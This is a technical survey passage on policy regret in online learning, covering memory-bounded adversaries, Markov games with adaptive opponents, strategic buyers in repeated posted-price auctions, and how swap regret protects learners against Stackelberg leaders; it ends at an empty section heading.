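Memory can do more harm than a switching fee. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe an adversary with memory 2 that takes the losses ℓ of a bandit game with switching costs and charges them one round late. In round t, every action has the loss

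$$\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\mathbf 1[x_{t-1}\ne x_{t-2}],$$

where the second term is 1 if the learner switched in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Full information reveals the current loss of every action, but these losses are all equal. The learner never sees what the loss would have been if it had acted differently one round earlier, so it knows no more than a bandit learner. The lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ therefore applies here too.

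Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open what an adversary with memory 1 can do under full information. A small change to their construction answers this. Let the adversary charge for the current switch instead of the previous one, and halve the loss to keep it between 0 and 1:

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\tfrac12\left(\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\mathbf 1[x_t\ne x_{t-1}]\right).$$

This loss depends on only one past action. The feedback in round t consists of the previous action's loss, which a bandit learner would have seen one round earlier, and a fee the learner already knows. So the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues carries over, divided by 2. An adversary that remembers only one action can therefore force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, even with full information.

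| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Oblivious with switching costs | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Any adversary with fixed memory m ≥ 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Unrestricted adaptive | T | T |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. These results also show that rare switching alone doesn't explain why mini-batching works against memory-bounded adversaries. Follow the lazy leader switches less often than mini-batching, but its guarantee covers only switching costs, not losses that depend on past actions in other ways. In games with such losses, the learner has to use some rounds to find out how the adversary responds to each action.

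### Structure that restores the square-root rate

Counterfactual feedback removes the need for these tests. After each round, the learner sees $f_t(y,\dots,y)$, the loss it would have had if it had always played y, for every action y. These losses don't depend on its own play, so it can run follow the lazy leader on them as if they were oblivious. The learner's actual loss differs from them only within m rounds after a switch. With $O(\sqrt T)$ switches, this adds $O(m\sqrt T)$ to the regret. Few environments provide such feedback, but a learner that knows the adversary's response rule can compute it. For example, a trader who knows the broker's fees can work out what any other sequence of trades would have cost.

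Partial extra feedback can also be enough. In some problems, playing one action reveals the losses of certain others, and a "feedback graph" records which ones. Gan reports that in 2026 Cesa-Bianchi and other co-authors determined which of these graphs allow regret of order $\sqrt T$ with switching costs, up to logarithmic factors.

Bandit feedback can suffice if the losses don't drift. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider switching costs when each action's losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A learner can then achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T\log\log\log T}$ with only on the order of $\log\log T$ switches, where $\log\log T$ is about 2.6 for a million rounds. The random-walk adversary forces more regret because its losses in different rounds depend on each other.

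The same idea works for *tallying bandits*, where the average loss of an action is a fixed but unknown function of how many times the learner played it in the last m rounds. For example, a radio station faces this problem if its listeners tire of songs they hear too often. Suppose the noise is independent from round to round. After the station has played a song for m rounds in a row, the song's average loss stays constant for as long as the station keeps playing it. The station can therefore use the low-switching learner and ignore the first m rounds after each switch. Because there are few switches, the ignored rounds add little regret, and the regret against the best constant action remains close to order $\sqrt T$.

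Alternating two songs may be much better than repeating either, but a learner that tests only constant actions can't discover this. The tally makes rotations easier to study. With two songs and m = 10, there are 1,024 possible sequences for the last ten rounds, but the station needs to know only 20 averages, one for each song and each tally from 1 to 10.

Convex losses help in a different way, because they allow the learner to change its action gradually. Suppose that a heating controller chooses a setting $x_t$ between 0 and 1, and that the room responds to the average of the current and previous settings. The loss is the distance between this average and a target $z_t$, which the controller sees after each round:

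$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\left|\tfrac12x_{t-1}+\tfrac12x_t-z_t\right|.$$

After every round, the controller moves its setting by 0.001 towards the latest target. This is gradient descent on $|x-z_t|$, the loss that a constant setting x would incur. Over a million rounds, its regret on these losses is at most 1,000 by the standard bound. The actual loss in a round differs from $|x_t-z_t|$ by at most half the last move, or 0.0005, which adds at most 500 to the regret. The policy regret is therefore at most 1,500. With steps of size $1/\sqrt T$, the same calculation gives a bound of $1.5\sqrt T$ for any T.

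The argument extends to longer memories if the loss changes at most in proportion to how far the past settings are from the current one. It also covers stable dynamics, where the influence of each setting shrinks by a constant factor every round, so the learner can ignore all but the recent past. But the learner must know how past settings affect the loss, because it needs to compute the loss it would have had from keeping one setting constant. A learner that has to choose between two web pages can't use the method, because it can't move between them in small steps.

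### Checking whether memory is bounded

In practice, the best reason to believe that an adversary's memory is bounded is knowing how the adversary works. A broker's fee depends only on the last trade, and a program that deletes its records after 30 days can't react to anything older, as long as no other part of the system keeps a copy. Past losses alone can't establish a bound, because an adversary that reacts only to the last 10 actions may have behaved so far exactly like one that will react to an action from 10,000 rounds ago when some rare condition is met. A strategic opponent can also pretend to have a short memory while it is being tested.

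But an experiment can refute a proposed bound on m. Suppose an operator who can run the system in many separate groups of users believes m is at most 7 days.

1. Assign the groups at random to different histories, such as a month of layout A or a month of layout B.
2. Show all groups the same layout for the next seven days.
3. Show them all that layout again on the eighth day and compare their losses.

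If the memory is at most seven days, the loss on the eighth day can't depend on the earlier month. A reliable difference between the groups on that day therefore refutes the bound. Comparing the groups on the same day matters because losses may change over time for reasons unrelated to the learner. The groups must also not influence each other, which is hard to ensure if their users talk or the groups compete for the same customers.

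If the experiment finds no difference, the conclusion is weaker, because it covers only the histories tested and small effects are easy to miss. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per observation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 at the 5% significance level requires about 1,570 independent observations in each of two arms. A difference that small still matters for mini-batching. If the earlier past can change each loss by up to δ after the first m rounds of a block, step 3 of the proof holds only to within δ per round, and the policy regret bound rises by at most δT. With δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, δT is 50,000, which is more than the bound of 42,680 calculated above.

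The operator also has to choose how long the blocks are. De Farias and Megiddo's follow-up considers fixed phases of L rounds, because growing phases may take too long to be useful in practice. The average reward may then remain up to $c/L^{\alpha}$ below the value of the best expert, however long the game lasts. With tit-for-tat, where c = 3 and α = 1, phases of 30 rounds limit this shortfall to 0.1. For an unknown opponent, c and α are unknown, so the operator can't calculate the shortfall. De Farias and Megiddo note a similar problem with doing all the exploration at the start, since the right time to stop may depend on quantities that the learner can't observe. A learner that stops exploring also can't notice if the environment later changes how it responds. Exploring at a constant rate avoids this, but the learner keeps spending a fixed share of its phases on experts that may be worse.

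## Adversaries in games with changing states

In the games so far, only the adversary's memory linked one round to the next. Markov games model settings such as chess or road traffic, where each move also changes the situation in which the players make their next moves. These games are much harder to learn, and even an opponent with no memory of earlier rounds can force linear regret for more rounds than anyone could play.

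### Episodes, states and policies

A Markov game consists of T episodes of H steps each. At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. The learner receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state.

For example, a security robot might guard a museum with three rooms against a thief. An episode is one night of ten steps, and the state is the room the robot is in. At each step, the robot stays or moves to the next room, while the thief keeps quiet or sets off an alarm that sends the robot elsewhere.

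The learner now chooses a policy for each episode instead of a single action. A *Markov* policy specifies an action for every state at every step, and a *general* policy may also use everything that happened earlier in the episode. The robot faces 30 combinations of room and step, with two actions in each, so it has $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, deterministic Markov policies. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are $A^{HS}$ such policies.

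The opponent also chooses policies, and external regret holds those policies fixed rather than individual moves. External regret makes more sense here than in single-action games, because a fixed opponent policy can still react within an episode. For example, if each episode is a ten-round match against a tit-for-tat player who starts afresh each match, a comparator that cooperates is scored with the opponent cooperating in response.

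### Why bounded memory is not enough

If a learner treats each policy as one action and uses mini-batching, its regret against memory-bounded adversaries grows with the number of actions K, roughly as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This exceeds T until T exceeds K, which takes a billion nights in the robot example.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* shows that no other method avoids this. The opponent in the paper sees the learner's policy for the coming episode, responds to it by a fixed rule and ignores all earlier policies. Suppose the thief stays away if the robot follows one secret policy, drawn at random from the N possible policies, and breaks in otherwise. The robot earns 1 for a night without a burglary and 0 for a night with one.

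A failed night rules out only the policy that the robot used. The probability that the robot uses the secret routine on night t is therefore at most t/N, and its expected total reward over T ≤ N nights is at most T(T + 1)/(2N), whereas the secret routine would have earned T. After a million nights the robot has earned at most 466 on average, so its policy regret is at least 999,534. The lower bound on regret is of order min{T, N}, so regret is linear until the robot could have tried a sizeable share of its policies. No mistake is permanent, unlike in Theorem 1 of Arora and colleagues, but trying every policy would take 2.9 million years.

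External regret is zero throughout because the reward depends only on what the thief does. It would not help if the thief disclosed his whole plan after each burglary, because his response to one policy contains no information about his response to another.

The proof gives the opponent the unusual power to react to the learner's policy itself, including its instructions for states the learner never reaches. In the paper's construction, the states follow the same path in every episode, so an opponent who saw only the learner's moves could distinguish at most $2^{10}$ = 1,024 kinds of episode. This number is much smaller than the number of policies, but still exponential in H.

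### Hard games without a reacting opponent

Other lower bounds don't need an opponent who reacts to the learner's policies. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a game resembling a combination lock to prove one for external regret when the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions.

1. At each step the learner is in state 0 or state 1 and has two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. A secret string of H bits, the same in every episode, determines the right action. In state 0 it is the bit for that step, and in state 1 it is the opposite.
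2. A single wrong action forfeits the high reward at the end of the episode.
3. In each episode the opponent draws a new random string, which decides at each step which of the two states lies on the right path. The states therefore look like coin tosses to the learner, whether its actions were right or wrong.

Only the final reward carries information, so the learner faces a bandit problem with $2^H$ actions. The learner's regret is at least of order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},\,T\}$, which is linear in $T$ until $T$ reaches about $2^H$, or a million episodes for $H = 20$. The opponent draws its strings independently of the learner's actions, so policy regret is just as large.

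Tian and colleagues therefore chose a weaker benchmark, the minimax value, which in a zero-sum game is the same as the maximin value. Their algorithm falls short of it by a total of order $T^{2/3}$, however many actions the opponent has. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows with an example that a player can meet this benchmark and still do much worse than the best fixed strategy. A rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Random play achieves the minimax value of zero, but playing paper throughout would have won half of the games and drawn the rest.

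Liu and colleagues returned to the best fixed Markov policy as the comparator and let the learner see the opponent's actions. External regret is still exponential in H, even if the opponent uses one fixed general policy in every episode. Their proof starts from decision problems in which the learner sees only signals about a hidden state, which can take exponentially many episodes to learn. In the corresponding Markov game, the opponent takes the place of the hidden state, and its action determines the next signal. The opponent knows everything that has happened in the episode, so it can calculate each signal's probability and draw one accordingly. Seeing this action tells the learner no more than the signal does. A similar argument covers an opponent who picks one of H Markov policies at random for each episode.

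If the opponent discloses its policy after every episode, external regret against Markov policies falls to order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$, where A counts pairs of actions and the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The learner can then estimate how every policy would have done and run a form of exponential weights over them. The regret of this method depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, which is only 21 for the robot. However, even if the learner knows the game and the opponent's short list of policies, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the game can achieve such a rate, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

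Disclosure also fails if the comparators include all general policies. In the proof, the learner gets a reward of 1 for matching the opponent's last move, which is random, so its average reward is 1/2. The best general policy in hindsight is a table that looks up the opponent's first H − 1 moves and predicts the last one. While T is well below $2^H$, few episodes share the same opening moves, so the table is nearly always right. Nobody could have written this table in advance, so the result is due more to an overly generous comparator than to the opponent.

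The table below lists the lower bounds, without constant factors.

| Source | Regret | What the learner sees besides states and rewards | Opponent | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | External | Nothing | New random policy each episode | $\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},T\}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | External | Opponent's actions | One fixed general policy | $\min\{T,2^H\}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | External | Opponent's actions | Random choice among H Markov policies | $\min\{T,2^H\}/H$ |
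| Liu and colleagues | External, general comparators | Opponent's actions and, afterwards, its policy | Random choice among $2^H$ Markov policies | $\min\{T,2^H\}$ |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Policy | Opponent's actions | Unlimited memory | $T$ |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Policy | Opponent's actions | Oblivious, L Markov policies | $\sqrt{T(SA/L)^L}$ |
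| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Policy | Opponent's actions | Fixed response to the current policy | $\min\{T,A^{HS}\}$ |

If S and L both equal H, then $(SA/L)^L$ equals $A^H$, so the bound for L policies is exponential in H. Only the bound for unlimited memory is linear in T no matter how long the game lasts.

### Opponents that answer similar policies similarly

The thief with the secret routine is so hard to learn because one changed instruction, for one room at one step, can change everything he does. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* rules this out. Let f be the opponent's fixed response rule, which turns the learner's last m policies, including the current one, into a Markov policy for the opponent. The opponent is *consistent* if, for any two sequences of learner policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m$ and $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^m$, and for every state s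 and step h,

$$\pi^i_h(\cdot\mid s)=\nu^i_h(\cdot\mid s)\ \text{for all } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m)_h(\cdot\mid s)=f(\nu^1,\dots,\nu^m)_h(\cdot\mid s).$$

The thief's behavior while the robot is in room 2 at step 5 can then depend only on what the robot's recent policies prescribe for that room and step. If the robot keeps its policy for long enough, it has to learn only 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 responses, one for each combination of step, room and action, instead of a billion.

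Against a consistent opponent who reacts only to the current policy, policy regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SABT\ln N}$ for N policies and B opponent actions, up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, this falls below the largest possible regret after tens of thousands of nights.

An opponent with a longer memory takes m − 1 episodes to adjust to each change in the learner's policy. The paper's second algorithm therefore changes policy rarely and discards the data from those episodes. Its regret is again of order $\sqrt T$, but with a factor of $1/\sqrt{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given state and action at a given step. If some policy takes the robot into a room with probability 1 in 10,000, the bound is 100 times larger than for $d^*=1$. It is not known whether this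 factor is necessary. The rate is better than the $T^{2/3}$ of bandit problems because the game and the response rule stay fixed, whereas the proof of the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound uses losses that drift.

Playing optimally against a known strategy requires consistency from opponents who care only about the current step, but not from those who plan ahead. The paper's argument that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents relies on this requirement, so it applies only to the first kind. Suppose the robot starts in room 1, an alarm at step 1 would send it to room 3, and the thief wants it to stay in one place. Policy P keeps the robot still if it is in room 1 after the first step, but makes it patrol if it is in room 3. Policy Q does the reverse. The policies agree at step 1, so a consistent thief has to make the same choice against both. A thief who plans ahead keeps quiet against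 P and sets off the alarm against Q, because the robot then stays still in both cases.

### Hidden states and smooth responses

In many games the players don't see the state. The robot may have to infer from noises where the thief is. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* studies policy regret in such games, where each player receives a private signal at every step. The opponent again has memory m and a fixed response rule.

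The paper replaces consistency with a *posterior-Lipschitz* condition. Let τ be what the opponent has observed so far in the episode, and let $S_{\tau,h}(\pi)$ be the forecast of the learner's action at step h that follows from τ if the learner uses policy π. Write $\pi^{1:m}$ for a sequence of m policies, $g_h$ for the opponent's action probabilities, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ for the sum of absolute differences. There must be a constant L such that, for every step and every τ,

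$$\left\lVert g_h(\cdot\mid\tau,\pi^{1:m})-g_h(\cdot\mid\tau,\nu^{1:m})\right\rVert_1\ \le\ L\,\max_i\left\lVert S_{\tau,h}(\pi^i)-S_{\tau,h}(\nu^i)\right\rVert_1 .$$

With L = 2, if the forecasts for two policies differ by 0.01, the opponent's responses can differ by at most 0.02. The forecast assumes that the opponent follows a fixed reference policy, such as acting at random. Otherwise the forecast would depend on the same opponent that the condition is supposed to restrict. The inequality must also hold under every description of the world that the learner considers possible.

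Under the *weak-revealing* condition, if two candidate descriptions of the world disagree about what happens after an action, the probabilities of the learner's next κ signals under the two descriptions must differ by at least a fixed multiple $\alpha>0$ of that disagreement. The robot need not hear immediately that a door has opened, but the noises of the next κ steps must provide some evidence of it. The condition excludes games that reveal nothing until the end, unless κ is about as large as H, and the paper's bounds for small games grow exponentially with κ.

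### One policy per epoch

The algorithm works in epochs and plays a single policy in each.

1. Collect all models, each a description of the world together with a response rule for the opponent, that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting model.
2. Find the model in this collection, and the policy, with the highest predicted reward.
3. Play that policy for m − 1 episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent remembers nothing else.
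4. Play it for up to $2^e$ more episodes in epoch e. After each one, compare the chosen model with the best-fitting model on all the data so far. If it fits worse by more than a set margin, end the epoch.

Choosing the most favourable model makes the learner try policies about which it knows little. If the model is right, the policy is good, and if it is wrong, the data will eventually contradict it. The test in step 4 makes the learner respond promptly when that happens. Without the test, and with m = 1, the first 18 epochs of a million-episode game would take 524,286 episodes, and the nineteenth policy would run for the remaining 475,714, however bad it was. The paper gives an example of a game that satisfies all its assumptions and in which a fixed schedule has an expected policy regret of at least T/4.

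With the test, policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\bar\beta_T$ measures how closely a model must fit the data to stay in the collection, and it also grows with m. The *Eluder dimension* $d_E$ measures, roughly, how many policies in a row can surprise the learner despite everything it has observed under the earlier ones.

In small games where only the last κ signals matter, both quantities are polynomial in H. With three states, two actions and three signals for each player, κ = 2 and H = 10, the bound falls below the largest possible regret after 157 million episodes. This calculation leaves out constants, logarithms, the memory term and the term for learning the opponent's response rule. Doubling H to 20 raises the figure eightfold to 1.26 billion, while the number of Markov policies rises from $2^{30}$ to $2^{60}$.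 The guarantee therefore avoids exponential growth in H but is far from practical. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because planning with hidden states is computationally hard even in a known game.

The matching lower bound, of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$, comes from an ordinary bandit problem in which the opponent always takes the same action. The learner chooses one of d routes, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others. The upper bound therefore has the best possible dependence on T and $d_E$, though perhaps not on H or m. An opponent with bounded memory and smooth responses doesn't worsen the $\sqrt T$ rate.

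The result extends to opponents who never forget entirely but give old policies less and less weight. Such an opponent keeps a running impression $z_t$ of the learner,

$$z_t=\gamma z_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\phi(\pi^t),$$

where $\phi(\pi^t)$ is a list of numbers describing the current policy and γ is between 0 and 1. Its response must change smoothly with $z_t$. After k episodes of a constant policy, what remains of the older impression has shrunk by a factor of $\gamma^k$. The learner therefore sets m to about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$, which for a million episodes is 146 if γ = 0.9 and 1,451 if γ = 0.99. It needs to know γ, or at least an upper bound on it.

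### Opponents that break the assumptions

Tit-for-tat satisfies the posterior-Lipschitz condition if each episode is one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent cooperates with the same probability as the learner did in the previous round, so L = 1 is enough. An opponent who cooperates only if the learner's policy cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9 violates the condition. Policies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.899 differ by 0.002 summed over both actions, but the opponent's responses to them differ by 2, which requires L ≥ 1,000. Pairs of policies closer to the threshold on either side require an even larger L, so no finite L is enough. The paper cites a 2025 counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that without some condition of this kind, sublinear policy regret can be impossible even when the signals are weakly revealing and the opponent has bounded memory and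 a fixed response rule.

The thief who plans ahead also violates the posterior-Lipschitz condition. The forecasts for step 1 are the same under P and Q, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, yet he responds differently to P and Q. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* gives opponents who best-respond to a smoothed estimate of the learner's policy as an example that satisfies the condition. In games with several steps, such opponents can violate it if their best response takes later steps into account.

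Smoothness isn't sufficient for a useful guarantee either. An opponent who ignores the learner's policy satisfies the condition with L = 0. This includes the opponent with one fixed general policy, for which Liu and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound. The square-root bound is consistent with their result because $d_E$ or $\bar\beta_T$ can be exponential in H. To get a useful guarantee, the learner has to start with a much simpler class of possible opponents that contains the real one. Every model in the class must also give every possible course of an episode a positive probability, which excludes fully predictable opponents unless one adds a little randomness to the models.

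The paper's results still do not cover opponents who punish a past move forever, or opponents whose response rule changes during the game, such as a thief who gets better at reading the robot's habits. The paper leaves changing response rules as an open problem.

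## Self-interested opponents in repeated games and auctions

Lower-bound proofs construct adversaries to make the learner fail. Customers, competitors and online platforms mostly care about their own payoffs. Such an opponent gains nothing from a strategy that only hurts the learner, but it may profit from knowing how the learner's algorithm works.

### When both players learn slowly

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues showed in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that external regret and policy regret no longer conflict if the opponent is itself a learner that changes its probabilities gradually. They treat the opponent's algorithm as a function from the player's past actions to the opponent's probabilities in the next round. The algorithm is *stable*, with parameters m and S(T), if replacing the player's last m actions with any others changes those probabilities by an expected total of at most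 S(T) over all T rounds.

Tit-for-tat isn't stable, but for exponential weights and EXP3, S(T) is of order $m\sqrt T$. One round shifts the probabilities by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$, so m rounds shift them by at most order $m/\sqrt T$, and summing over T rounds gives $m\sqrt T$.

The proof compares the player's total reward with that of a fixed action *a* in two steps.

1. Suppose the opponent keeps its actual probabilities. Switching to *a* then gains at most the player's external regret R(T).
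2. Now let the opponent react as if the player's last m actions had all been *a*. This changes its probabilities by at most S(T) in total, so it changes the reward of *a* by at most a constant times S(T).

The policy regret is therefore at most R(T) plus a constant times S(T), which is sublinear if the player has no external regret and the opponent is stable.

This comparator replaces only the last m actions, but exponential weights depends on the whole history of play. The difference matters in the following game, where the first number is the player's reward and the second is the opponent's.

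| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always earns the player 1 more than Down. If both sides use exponential weights, the player soon settles on Up and the opponent on Left, and each earns about 1 a round. If the player had played Down from the start, the opponent would have learned to play Right, and the player would have earned nearly 2 a round. The policy regret against always playing Down is therefore about $T$. The theorem still holds, because a few rounds of Down would hardly have changed the opponent's play. But it gives no useful guarantee once $m$ reaches $\sqrt T$, so it doesn't cover a player who could have trained the opponent over the whole game.

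### Policy equilibrium

If neither player has linear external regret, the record of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over pairs of actions in which neither player would gain on average by switching to a fixed action if the other player's actions stayed the same.

A *policy equilibrium* takes the other player's reaction into account. When players have a memory of one action, each follows a rule that chooses its next action based on the other's last one. A distribution over pairs of such rules is a policy equilibrium if it can produce long-run play in which each player earns at least as much as it would by repeating any fixed action while the other applies its rule to that action. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that when both players have sublinear policy regret, their play converges to the set of these equilibria.

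Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, because the rules may ignore the other player's past actions, and the two conditions are then the same. The converse is false, since two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate are in a policy equilibrium but each has linear external regret, which rules out a coarse correlated equilibrium. Low policy regret for both players allows more outcomes than low external regret does, including some that are better for both.

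### A buyer who rejects good prices

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who learns what price to charge. In each round the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, and the same buyer accepts or rejects it. Advertising exchanges work like this when an auction has only one bidder. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer picks the strategy that maximises her total surplus, which is her value minus the price, summed over the rounds in which she buys.

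Suppose a buyer values each item at 0.8 but accepts only prices up to 0.1. A no-regret seller learns to charge about 0.1 and earns about 100 in 1,000 rounds. A truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to her value, would have paid almost 800. The seller's external regret is sublinear because 0.1 is the best fixed price against this buyer. Policy regret is no larger because the buyer's rule ignores past prices.

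Amin and colleagues therefore defined *strategic regret* as the revenue from offering the best fixed price to a truthful buyer, minus the revenue from a buyer who responds optimally to the seller's algorithm. Unlike policy regret, which changes the prices but keeps the buyer's strategy, strategic regret accounts for the different strategy she would have chosen if the seller had committed to a price just below 0.8.

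If the buyer values future surplus as much as present surplus, every seller algorithm has a strategic regret of at least T/12 for some buyer value. The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale by averaging the prices and purchases over all rounds. In this sale the buyer reports a value, and she does best to report it truthfully because her best strategy in the repeated game does at least as well as imitating a buyer with a different value. No such sale can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer. A seller who posted random prices regardless of the past would get honest answers and could work out the buyer's value, but using this knowledge to set prices would give her a reason to lie.

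Discounting restores learning. Let the buyer multiply her surplus by a factor γ for each round she has to wait. Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm starts with a price of 1 and multiplies it by $\sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$ after each rejection, a cut of about 0.1% if T is a million. By rejecting a price, the buyer gives up a purchase now to save 0.1% on every later one. Working out her best strategy for a value of 0.8 and a million rounds gives:

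| γ | Price at which she starts to buy | Seller's revenue | Strategic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.792 | 792,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.728 | 727,500 | 72,500 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 800 | 799,200 |

The patient buyer in the last row rejects more than 7,000 offers and then pays almost nothing. In general, the algorithm's strategic regret is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$, where $T_\gamma$ is the sum of the discount factors over all rounds. Every algorithm has regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ against some buyer.

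A second algorithm handles buyers whose values vary from round to round. It alternates between trying all prices and charging the one that did best. While it charges that price, the buyer has no reason to lie, because her answers don't affect later prices. Longer trials also discourage lying, since she has to forgo more purchases to mislead the seller.

Later work improved the rate for buyers with a fixed value. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) introduced an algorithm that deters the buyer from rejecting prices below her value. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best possible rate for γ below 1 is of order log log T, which hardly grows. The constant must still grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ), by Amin and colleagues' lower bound, so patient buyers still cost the seller revenue.

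### Committing to a strategy against a learner

In the game with Up and Down, a player gains by committing to Down and letting the opponent adapt, but gains even more by committing to a mixture. If the player chooses Down slightly more than half of the time, Right is still the opponent's best response, and the player earns almost 2.5 a round. The player who commits is called the leader. The leader's *Stackelberg value*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most it can earn by committing to a mixture when the opponent responds optimally.

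Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, under a mild assumption about the learner's payoffs. The leader only has to repeat the same mixture, because the learner then faces a stationary environment and finds the best response.

Some learners allow the leader to earn far more. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call an algorithm *mean-based* if it rarely plays an action whose total reward so far is well below that of another. Exponential weights, EXP3 and follow the perturbed leader are all mean-based in their usual forms. Deng and colleagues give a game in which a leader can exploit any such learner. Here the leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first. (The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks as T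 grows in the original.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid. To make Right a best response, the leader has to play Top at least half the time, which reduces its average payoff to 0 or less. Its Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far.

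| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

Mid is the learner's best response throughout the second half, but its losses from the first half keep the learner from playing it before the game ends. The leader earns 900 instead of 0.

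The learner ends with 0, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. Its policy regret is zero too, because the leader's plan doesn't depend on what the learner does. But the learner would have earned 450 more if it had played Mid each time it played Right, and that regret is linear, at 0.45T. The simplification matters little in a long game. Over a million rounds against exponential weights, the same plan earns the leader about 888,500, compared with 900,000 against the simplified learner.

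Finding the leader's best plan in general is harder. Deng and colleagues describe the learner by its running total for each action and treat the leader's problem as controlling those totals, but they leave open how to compute the best plan.

### Swap regret as a protection

*Swap regret* measures the mistake in this example. Let $a_t$ be the leader's action, $b_t$ the learner's action and u the learner's reward. The swap regret is

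$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(a_t,\phi(b_t))-u(a_t,b_t)\right],$$

where φ ranges over all rules that replace each action with some fixed action, possibly itself. External regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a leader can't average more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with sublinear swap regret.

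1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, average the leader's actions over the rounds in which the learner played b. The result is a mixture $\alpha_b$.
2. If b were much worse than the best response to $\alpha_b$, replacing b in those rounds would gain a lot. Low swap regret means that this can happen in only a small share of rounds.
3. In all other rounds, b is close to a best response to $\alpha_b$, so the leader earns at most about its Stackelberg value on average.

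A leader facing a learner with low swap regret therefore loses almost nothing by repeating its Stackelberg strategy every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes. The same limit on the leader's earnings applies against any no-regret learner if the players' payoffs always add up to a constant, or if the learner has only two actions, since low external regret then implies low swap regret. In other games, the learner needs low swap regret for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a leader earns more than its Stackelberg value by a total that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

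*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a learner with low swap regret escapes the trap with Top and Bottom. The learner keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it moves to Right after round 550, it starts a new record. In that record Mid earns 1 a round and Right earns nothing, so the learner soon switches to Mid, and the leader then loses 2 a round.

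Blum and Mansour's construction, which turns any no-regret learner into one with low swap regret, keeps these records by running one copy of the learner for each action. This slows learning, since with K actions and full information the bound on swap regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, about $\sqrt K$ times the usual bound on external regret. Low swap regret also only caps the opponent's payoff at the Stackelberg value, so an opponent can still profit from committing first.

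The limit that low regret places on the leader's earnings can also take a very long time to have any effect. In a game adapted from Hartline, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and otherwise nothing. The learner earns 0.001 if it answers Up with Right, and otherwise nothing. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to Up is Right. But each time the learner answers Up with Left, its regret rises by only 0.001. Over a million rounds, exponential weights has a regret bound of 589, which allows the leader to earn up to 589,000. If the leader plays Up throughout, it earns about 256,000, far more than the Stackelberg value, while the learner's regret is only 256.

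### Auctions in which the buyer's value changes

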